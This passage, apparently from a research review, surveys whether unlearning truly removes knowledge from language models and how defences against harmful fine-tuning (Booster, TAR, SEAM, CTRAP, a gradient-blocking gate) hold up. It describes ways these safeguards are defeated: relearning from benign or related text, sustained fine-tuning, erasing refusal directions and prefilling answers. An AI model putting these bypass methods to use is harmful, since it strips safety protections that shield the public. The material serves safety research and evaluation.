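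Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on unwanted topics in a random direction while keeping its other activations steady. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, so the model could not succeed just by recovering familiar wording.

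For the pretrained facts, accuracy on the test group recovered to at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent, for example, 88 percent of that would be 70.4 percent, or about 83 percent of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. With RMU, it survived even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent.

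The results differed for the fourth set, which consisted of random birth years for invented people. Deeb and Roger first taught the model these birth years by fine-tuning. Most of this information also came back after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent after the other two methods. That is close to the result for a model that had never seen the birth years, which scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining. By this test, unlearning can apparently remove some facts.

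Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which would make them easier to erase. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts may therefore overstate how well an unlearning method works. Harmful abilities come mostly from pretraining, so the first three sets are the closer analogy. The birthday result was also sensitive to a small data flaw. In an earlier version of the set, a few names appeared twice with different years, and the information came back after all three methods.

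Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts would not reveal the rest. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to hide particular birthdays while still giving others from the same set. They stored the birthdays in the first half of the layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to hide the chosen ones. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent. Their method works only for facts that reveal nothing about each other. A skill such as programming can't be split into independent parts like that, and many harmful abilities are skills.

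### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that the retraining data need not come from the unlearned material. In one test, they had Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn 200 questions and answers it had learned about ten invented authors. They then retrained it on some of the same material, leaving out every mention of certain book titles, and the model began to produce the missing titles again. Because the titles were invented, it could not have picked them up from general knowledge.

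A similar test used Llama-2-7B and the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, the model was retrained on passages that never named Hermione Granger, and it recovered her name. In both tests, the missing words came back more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning. In the test with invented authors, recovery declined after about 40 retraining steps.

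For dangerous knowledge, Hu and colleagues retrained the model on text from public articles on related subjects, after checking that the text answered none of the test questions. In one example, GPT-4 graded the model's answers about a virus 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning, and 8 again after retraining on text from two articles. The grade measured how relevant and helpful the answer was, so it is weaker evidence than an exact book title. A fluent model could earn a good grade with plausible biology that it had never unlearned.

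Hu and colleagues attributed the effect to shared subject matter, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that subject matter plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. If the unlearned examples all follow the same pattern, training on other sentences with that pattern can undo the suppression. Breaking up the pattern before unlearning made unlearning faster and relearning harder. This changes the explanation of what brings the knowledge back, but the invented titles must still have been stored somewhere. The result also resembles Zheng and colleagues' finding that a model had kept its facts but no longer used them to answer questions.

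A mild relearning test can also miss knowledge that is present. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edits a model so that it no longer completes a memorised secret. After fifty steps of training on background text, the probability of the secret was still below 0.0026. It stayed below 0.016 in a randomly initialised model never trained on the secret, so the test gave no sign that the edited model retained it. Yet a probe of the edited model's activations still detected the secret perfectly, and training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. The fast recovery alone would be weak evidence, because any model might learn a short secret in a few steps. Combined with the probe result, it is good evidence that the edit had only suppressed the secret.

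### Whether unlearning is reversible

Those early results come from old models, and unlearning methods have changed since. Later studies have mostly confirmed the results, while distinguishing models that retain suppressed knowledge from models that unlearning has broken. Both kinds score badly on the unlearned topic, and a broken model may also relearn slowly.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares activations before and after unlearning to sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it damages knowledge the model was meant to keep. Forgetting is reversible when accuracy collapses but the internal representations stay largely intact. Developers want irreversible forgetting with no wider damage, and test scores alone can't show that they have achieved it.

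*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) links such internal measurements to relearning. It scores how much unlearning changed a model's internal structure, both on the target topic and on general text, and then retrains 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions that changed mainly on the target topic regained a lot of accuracy on dangerous biology and cybersecurity, 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after an adaptive variant of it. When a model's structure had also changed a lot on general text, slow recovery was more likely a sign of collapse than of successful removal. Across all versions, a larger change on the target topic went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). A large internal change therefore doesn't prove removal, though 11 models is a small sample.

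*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) also looks for knowledge that remains accessible inside released models, across eight unlearning methods, and uses it to predict recovery. It fixes the rules of the relearning attack in advance, so researchers can't choose an attack to suit their conclusion.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides the missing baseline, a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten. In its experiments, Llama 2 models quickly relearned facts about invented authors after three common unlearning methods. The paper's own method slowed relearning but still fell short of the retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

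### The same answers from different networks

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning methods fail only because the resulting models don't closely match a model that never learned the material. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero.

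The two models now gave nearly the same outputs, even on Korean. But when Lee, Foote and colleagues trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and then copied an oracle that could only add and subtract. The researchers tried ten learning rates and compared the models at whichever rate restored the most ability, so the gap did not depend on a convenient choice of rate.

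A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same oracle relearned at about the oracle's own slow rate. Both copies had learned to produce the same outputs, so the difference came from the network's history. This result is the most useful of these for thinking about refusal because safety training also works through output probabilities, and here even near-perfect agreement with a model that lacked the knowledge did not remove it from the network that already had it.

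The result suggests that knowledge can be truly removed by first suppressing it and then training a fresh network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs (distillation). Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this after three unlearning methods. The fresh networks relearned more slowly every time, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Results were worst when the suppressed model, which served as the teacher, performed poorly. After RMU in the arithmetic test, for example, the teacher got only 62 percent of addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80 percent after a better method.

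Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. More damage made relearning slower and repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the repaired models resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. The method needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

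The method did less well on a realistic model. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B and the dangerous-knowledge questions in WMDP. Relearning slowed, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between lost ability and resistance to relearning. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair works on a large model.

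### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. Most unlearning studies lack this comparison. An automatic search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. In the last stage of training, the weak filter removed only flagged documents that a trained classifier also judged dangerous.

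Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter used less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train the model. But the filter has to be in place before pretraining begins, and pretraining was expensive. All the pretraining runs shared a computing contract worth $476,000.

The table gives accuracy before any attack. The first row uses multiple-choice questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In the second row, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25 percent on every test.

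| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better in the multiple-choice format, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or learned to spot likely answers. The unfiltered model didn't know very much either, which limits how much knowledge the filter could be shown to remove.

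O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of these methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats soon undid circuit breaking too, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. Unrelated training can therefore restore knowledge a model has suppressed but not supply knowledge it never had.

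This resistance has limits. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect suitable data to be harder to obtain than computing time, noting that the documents and questions for WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce.

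Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information placed in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about it, because they could still read and apply a scientific text. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers also added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this didn't reliably improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

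### Retained and absent knowledge in a learning curve

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directly compared relearning after unlearning with relearning after data filtering. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried four ways of keeping biology out or removing it. They then trained each model on biology and counted the tokens needed to bring its loss down to that of an ordinary model.

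One model learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU. Two others were trained without the biology articles, and a stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science from the training data of one of them. The fourth was trained with selective gradient masking, which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a reserved set of weights and sets those weights to zero at the end.

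| Model | Biology tokens needed | Share of the strictly filtered model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million | 14% |
| Biology filtered out | 85 million | 92% |
| Biology and related sciences filtered out | 92 million | 100% |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 million | 100% |

The unlearned model needed 79 million fewer tokens than the strictly filtered one. Some of that difference could have come from training on related sciences, which also helps in learning biology. The filtered model trained on medicine, chemistry and earth science needed only 7 million fewer tokens than the strictly filtered one, which gives a rough measure of this effect. Related knowledge therefore explains only a small part of the unlearned model's advantage, and most of the rest must come from biology knowledge that unlearning didn't remove.

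The relearning curves differ in shape as well as length. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that the loss falls steeply almost at once when a model relearns after RMU, but gradually when the model was trained on filtered data. We would expect a sharp early drop if a few steps undid RMU's scrambling and exposed knowledge that was already there.

However, the size of the gap depends on the filter. In the same study's 1.8-billion-parameter models, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after filtering out individual dangerous tokens as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents. A filter that lets relevant text through leaves the model with some knowledge to build on when it relearns. The gap also widened with model size, because RMU lost its resistance to relearning faster as models grew.

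The last row of the table shows that a network can learn something and then really lose it. But to achieve this, Shilov and colleagues had to force the knowledge into weights they could delete, from the start of training. Refusal training doesn't do this, so their success doesn't make the removal account of refusal more likely.

Models can also relearn slowly for reasons other than ignorance. *DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with updates during pretraining that suppress the unwanted subject. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or RMU. If the filtered models already knew no medicine, ignorance could not explain the extra resistance. The updates may have suppressed medical knowledge that got past the filter, or they may have made the weights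 harder to train on medicine. Nguyen, Le and colleagues' flat models, which still refused but learned slowly from harmful data, show that the second explanation is possible.

### Knowledge and the willingness to use it

Filtering does much less to make refusal last. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that other researchers had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests and answers for 1,218 steps, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning. When the prompt instead contained examples of harmful requests followed by compliant answers, it was considerably easier to get harmful answers from the filtered model.

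O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but not for general tendencies such as complying with a request. Any model that can follow instructions can attempt to follow a harmful one. They also discuss other researchers' proposal that a model may need some exposure to harmful text to recognise and reject it. The experiment used small models and can't establish either explanation.

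The distinction limits the analogy with unlearning. Insults need only ordinary English, so no filter could prevent them without ruining the model. Where a harmful answer needs specialised knowledge, a developer could remove that knowledge and leave refusal as easy to undo as before. A jailbroken model would then comply but give poor answers.

### Further training of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, lets us examine both parts together. Before OpenAI published the weights, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools.

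First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. So even in a large model with extensive safety training, refusal could be removed without noticeable damage to general ability.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on biology, with access to a web browser, and its scores rose substantially on several tests. On one set of open questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the retrained version scored above the human expert level of about 20 percent. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the browser. Finding faults in laboratory procedures required more skill, and the model remained below the experts on this task even after training on data made for it.

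Cybersecurity serves as a partial control because the released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so refusal was not hiding any ability that training could unlock. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved its results on the hardest set only slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods of drawing out ability added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, the model solved nothing without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, so the small gain reflects the limits of the training as much as the model's knowledge. Still, the contrast with biology is what one would expect if further training mainly unlocked abilities the model already had.

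OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either area. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The study shows less about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data, reusing filters built for GPT-4o, and had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well in biology. This doesn't conflict with the results in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the biology text is far milder than the filtering in that paper, and the two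 models differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also didn't train gpt-oss on the documents that the filters had removed, and they note that doing so might have increased its abilities further.

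## Attempts to build refusal that survives fine-tuning

Filtering dangerous material out of training data limits how much dangerous information a jailbroken model can give, but it does little to keep a model refusing. Several research groups have therefore tried to change how an aligned model responds to further training. Their designs also test the gate account. If refusal only blocks abilities that the model keeps, strengthening the block should only delay harmful answers until training has moved the weights far enough. Protection should last longer if the model lacks the ability, or if the weight changes that unblock it also ruin the model's general competence.

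### Who controls the training

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the whole process, so it can attach a temporary jailbreaking module, constrain the first few tokens of each answer, or give suspicious examples less weight, as the full *Antibody* method does. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do any of this, because anyone who downloads them chooses the data, optimiser, learning rate and length of training. All the protection therefore has to be in the weights already.

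Some defences built for the first setting change only the alignment stage, so researchers have also tested them in the second. A defence that fails in the second setting may still help a provider, because the provider can limit how long it trains a customer's model.

### Weakening each harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed a defence for fine-tuning services that limits how much the model learns from one step on harmful data. Their alignment objective is

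$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the usual alignment loss, $h$ is the loss on harmful data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in the large brackets is how much the harmful loss falls after a simulated step of length $\alpha$, which is essentially the sharpness that *Antibody* also reduces. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, a gradient of length 2 adds about 1 to the objective, and one of length 0.2 adds about 0.1.

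The main tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a tenth of the data replaced by harmful examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the defended model gave harmful answers to 8.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 33.7 percent for a model with ordinary alignment. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 50.9 and 75.3 percent. Huang, Hu and colleagues also found that harmfulness rose with the proportion of harmful data, and called this a common weakness of defences applied during alignment.

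Their loss measurements suggest the ability to produce harmful answers was still there. The Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower loss on harmful answers than the ordinarily aligned model, although it refused harmful requests. This may be because Booster shrank the gradient partly by letting the model fit harmful answers beyond their opening words. The objective allows this because it penalises a fall in the harmful loss but not a low starting value.

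Flatness may also slow training less with AdamW, the optimiser used in these experiments, than with plain gradient descent. In plain gradient descent, a gradient a hundred times smaller makes each step a hundred times shorter. AdamW divides the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, so the steps hardly change if all the gradients shrink by the same factor. When harmful and harmless examples are mixed, however, a smaller harmful gradient has less influence relative to the harmless ones.

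Tests in *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show this pattern. With mixed data, Booster cut the average share of harmful answers from 22.7 to 3.1 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 15.4 to 2.7 percent in Qwen2-7B. With purely harmful data, the share fell only from 34.2 to 29.7 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 22.4 to 16.5 percent in Qwen2-7B. In Gemma2-9B, Booster made almost no difference with purely harmful data (39.0 against 39.4 percent). The purely harmful sets generally contained more harmful examples, so the optimiser may explain only part of the contrast.

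### Training against simulated attacks

Booster simulates a single step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate whole fine-tuning runs in a method for released models called TAR (tampering attack resistance). Their main aim was to stop a model from regaining knowledge useful for weapons, as measured by WMDP. They first suppressed this knowledge with an existing kind of unlearning, then trained the model on

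$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures the model after a simulated attack, and the second preserves its performance and internal activity on other text. Differentiating through an entire attack would take a great deal of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

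The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When they tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered. They then rewarded high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many tokens, which eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its run. They report resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 attacks.

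Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful material into random noise. The original RepNoise tests presented the fine-tuning data in a fixed order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the worst runs at the two higher learning rates produced models about as harmful as those from attacks on the undefended model.

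TAR's results depended just as much on chance. For each of three attacks from the original tests, at least one of five runs raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60 percent, close to the level before unlearning. The published results for both defences fell within the range of the new runs, so they were real outcomes, but repeated runs did not reliably reproduce them.

TAR resisted fine-tuning because the training was unstable. In the attacks that TAR often withstood, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. When training was stable from the start, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge returned. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy objective because the alternative protected the model only early in an attack, yet the released model still seems to have depended on that early protection.

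Neither RepNoise nor TAR had removed what it was meant to remove. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and those examples could hardly have taught it the missing content. TAR's knowledge also returned when Qi, Wei and colleagues trained only on the text meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The TAR result is slightly weaker evidence, because they call this text "the original retain set", and the TAR team found that an early version of it contained a lot of biology, which may have helped the model relearn.

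The TAR team responded to that discovery by cleaning the data and releasing a new model. The first model scored near the guessing level of 25 percent on WMDP in the standard format but above 45 percent when the questions were formatted as a chat. The new model did not have this weakness. The team also reduced its claim of resistance from up to 5,000 steps, the figure Qi, Wei and colleagues cite, to hundreds in the later version of the paper. Qi, Wei and colleagues checked with the developers of both defences that they had reproduced the methods correctly. Huang, Hu and colleagues described the failures as corner cases and argued that work on alignment-stage defences should continue.

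Qi, Wei and colleagues left the version of TAR aimed at refusal out of their tests because its reported benefit was only marginal.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

Another approach accepts that a model will keep its harmful abilities and ties them to everything else it can do. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. It adds a term to the training loss that is smallest when the gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions:

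$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ is the gradient on ordinary data. A training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If $g_b = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-3, 4)$, their cosine is −0.6, and a step with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by 0.03. SEAM has two further terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers so that an attacker needs more steps, and the other trains refusals.

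In one test, Wang, Zhu and Wang built the defence from seven categories of harmful data and attacked Llama-2-7B with examples from the other seven. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful and the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
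| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the highest rate the model was close to guessing, so it was harmless because it had lost its general abilities. But self-destruction doesn't explain all of SEAM's protection. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was ordinary instructions, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. The SEAM model's ability score was 50.8 percent, almost the same as before the attack.

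Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, an attacker can in principle avoid the trap. In the example above, some weight changes would lower the harmful loss without changing the ordinary loss. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that SEAM withstood attacks that tried to preserve general ability, but they leave attacks designed around the trap to future work. They also found that a collapsed model was extremely hard to restore. This is a weaker deterrent when the model has been released, because an attacker can keep a copy of the original download and start again.

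CTRAP sets a similar trap for a fine-tuning service. During alignment, Yi and colleagues simulate one harmful step and train the model so that, after such a step, it would predict a fixed word whatever the context:

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The first term is ordinary alignment. The second is the average penalty for failing to predict the word "error" throughout ordinary conversations, measured at the weights the model would have after the harmful step. In one example, a CTRAP model fine-tuned on harmful data began a reply normally, then repeated "error" over and over.

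The next table averages the share of harmful answers over five amounts of harmful data.

| Model | No defence, all harmful | CTRAP, all harmful | No defence, mixed | CTRAP, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 39.4% | 5.2% | 16.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 1.3% |

Even this protection weakened as the attack grew. In Gemma2-9B, harmful answers rose from 2.5 percent with 300 purely harmful examples to 11.3 percent with 500, compared with 65.5 percent in the undefended model. On these numbers alone, a trap looks much more durable than a strengthened refusal, as we would expect from the gate account.

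### Longer training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such results last. It classified fifteen defenses by their intended effect on an attack. Twelve, including Booster and TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, an approach the paper calls anchoring. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and the older SDD, try to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability.

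They argue that all fifteen defences share a limitation. Each protects the model against only a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains that protection as the weights move further. Suppose a defence flattens the harmful loss within a distance of 1 from the released weights, and training moves the weights 0.001 per step in a steady direction. The defence would look excellent in a 500-step test, which ends halfway across the flat region, but might show no protection in a 1,500-step test, which goes past the region's edge.

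To check this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, including Booster, CTRAP and SDD, to Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked each model at three learning rates, each time with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

Harmfulness increased between the start and end of all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.372. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended version scored 0.528, so the defences had almost no benefit left.

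The results varied more on other models. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended version. With VAA, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241 while its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have gained little from it. With CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and its ability fell by only 0.073, so the trap barely worked.

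This doesn't contradict CTRAP's own results, since the two attacks differed in scale. Yi and colleagues used at most 500 distinct harmful examples at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Zloczower and colleagues used 18 times as many examples and learning rates up to ten times higher. A service that keeps customers within the original limits might still benefit from CTRAP, but a developer releasing weights can't rely on it.

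The results only partly support the gate account. Strengthened refusals eroded, as it predicts. But on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest rate, the two traps failed as completely as the four anchoring defences, so these attempts to entangle harmful and general abilities gave no lasting advantage. SEAM, which was not among the defences tested, may do better because it opposes the two gradients more directly.

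Eventual failure is also weak evidence that the ability was there all along, because 9,000 harmful examples could teach a model a good deal. Yi and colleagues tested two unlearning defences that initially kept the harmful loss high, but it fell to about the undefended level within 400 steps. They similarly attribute the drop to the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves in place. The timing in the longer tests is stronger evidence. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same range of training as in the undefended model. This fits retained abilities better than slow learning from scratch.

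### Blocking the gradient

A developer could also add a component to the model that directly interferes with training. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a Unidirectional Safety Gate, a fixed component after the last transformer layer that keeps harmful examples' gradients from reaching the layers below. They assume a setting between a controlled service and a fully open release, in which users can train most of the weights but cannot easily remove the gate.

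The component has two parts. The first takes a token's activations, written as a row of numbers $h$, and outputs

$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\, h$$

This multiplies the activations by a single number. Huang, Zeng and colleagues choose the fixed matrix $W$ so that $hW$ is close to zero for a set of known harmful examples. Every term in this layer's gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^{\top}$, so the gradient through it is also close to zero. The second part reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay essentially the same.

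Reversing the multiplication also reverses its effect on the gradient. In a one-number version, $y = wh^3$ with $w = 0.001$ and $h = 2$, the derivative with respect to $h$ is $3wh^2 = 0.012$. The inverse function, which recovers $h$ from $y$, has a derivative of about 83, and the product of the two is 1. The pair would therefore pass gradients through unchanged wherever the inverse exists. In the experiments, an explicit rule blocks gradients by setting them to zero whenever $\lVert hW \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ is at or below a threshold.

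With this rule in place, fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples did not change the attack success rate in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. Without it, the rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1 to 74 percent on one dataset and from 3.5 to 78 percent on another. But the set-up nearly guarantees this success, because training cannot change the model if every gradient is zero. Huang, Zeng and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in a reference collection, and the attacker's examples came from that collection.

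Harmful examples from outside the collection tended to have low ratios too, so some of the protection should extend to them. When a few examples escaped the block, the gate usually survived small updates, but large enough ones could break it. The method is also hard to scale, because a larger and more varied harmful collection leaves fewer directions for $W$ to use.

As in the models aligned for flatness, the refusals and the high loss on harmful answers remain, but here a rule removes the gradient. Blocking the gradient prevents one way of eliciting the harmful ability, but it doesn't show that the model has lost that ability.

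Models hardened against fine-tuning remain open to other attacks. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) tested several such defences by erasing refusal directions and by supplying the opening of an answer, which raised attack success from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent. Because these attacks involved no training, the models must have kept the abilities needed to answer. The paper concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose tests include a self-destructive model, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because other attacks remain possible.

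### What the defences cost

The designs differ widely in what they take from ordinary users.

| Design | Measured cost to ordinary use | Extra work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Little or none on users' tasks | About 3.4 times the alignment time |
| TAR | Mathematics score down from 74.4 to 4.8 percent; nonsense in reply to basic biology questions | Simulated attacks throughout training |
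| SEAM | Average ability score down from 51.6 to 50.8 percent | About 3 times as long as without the opposing-gradient term |
| CTRAP | Average accuracy on users' tasks within a point of ordinary alignment | 2.9 times the alignment time and 6.72 GB more memory |
| Unidirectional Safety Gate | Blocks learning from up to 31 percent of safe examples | No further training |

The extra computing is a modest burden because a developer does it only once. TAR's loss of ability is much more serious, and the original tests covered too few tasks to reveal it. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the corrected TAR model gave garbled answers even to questions such as "What is microbiology?". Suppressing one kind of knowledge had also damaged the model's ordinary refusals, and harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

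Excess refusal was less of a problem for SEAM. Its model wrongly refused 16 percent of safe prompts, compared with 24 percent for the undefended model. After fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions, that share fell to 8 percent and general ability held steady. This test is useful because a trap that was also triggered by such data would damage models that doctors or security researchers fine-tune for legitimate work.

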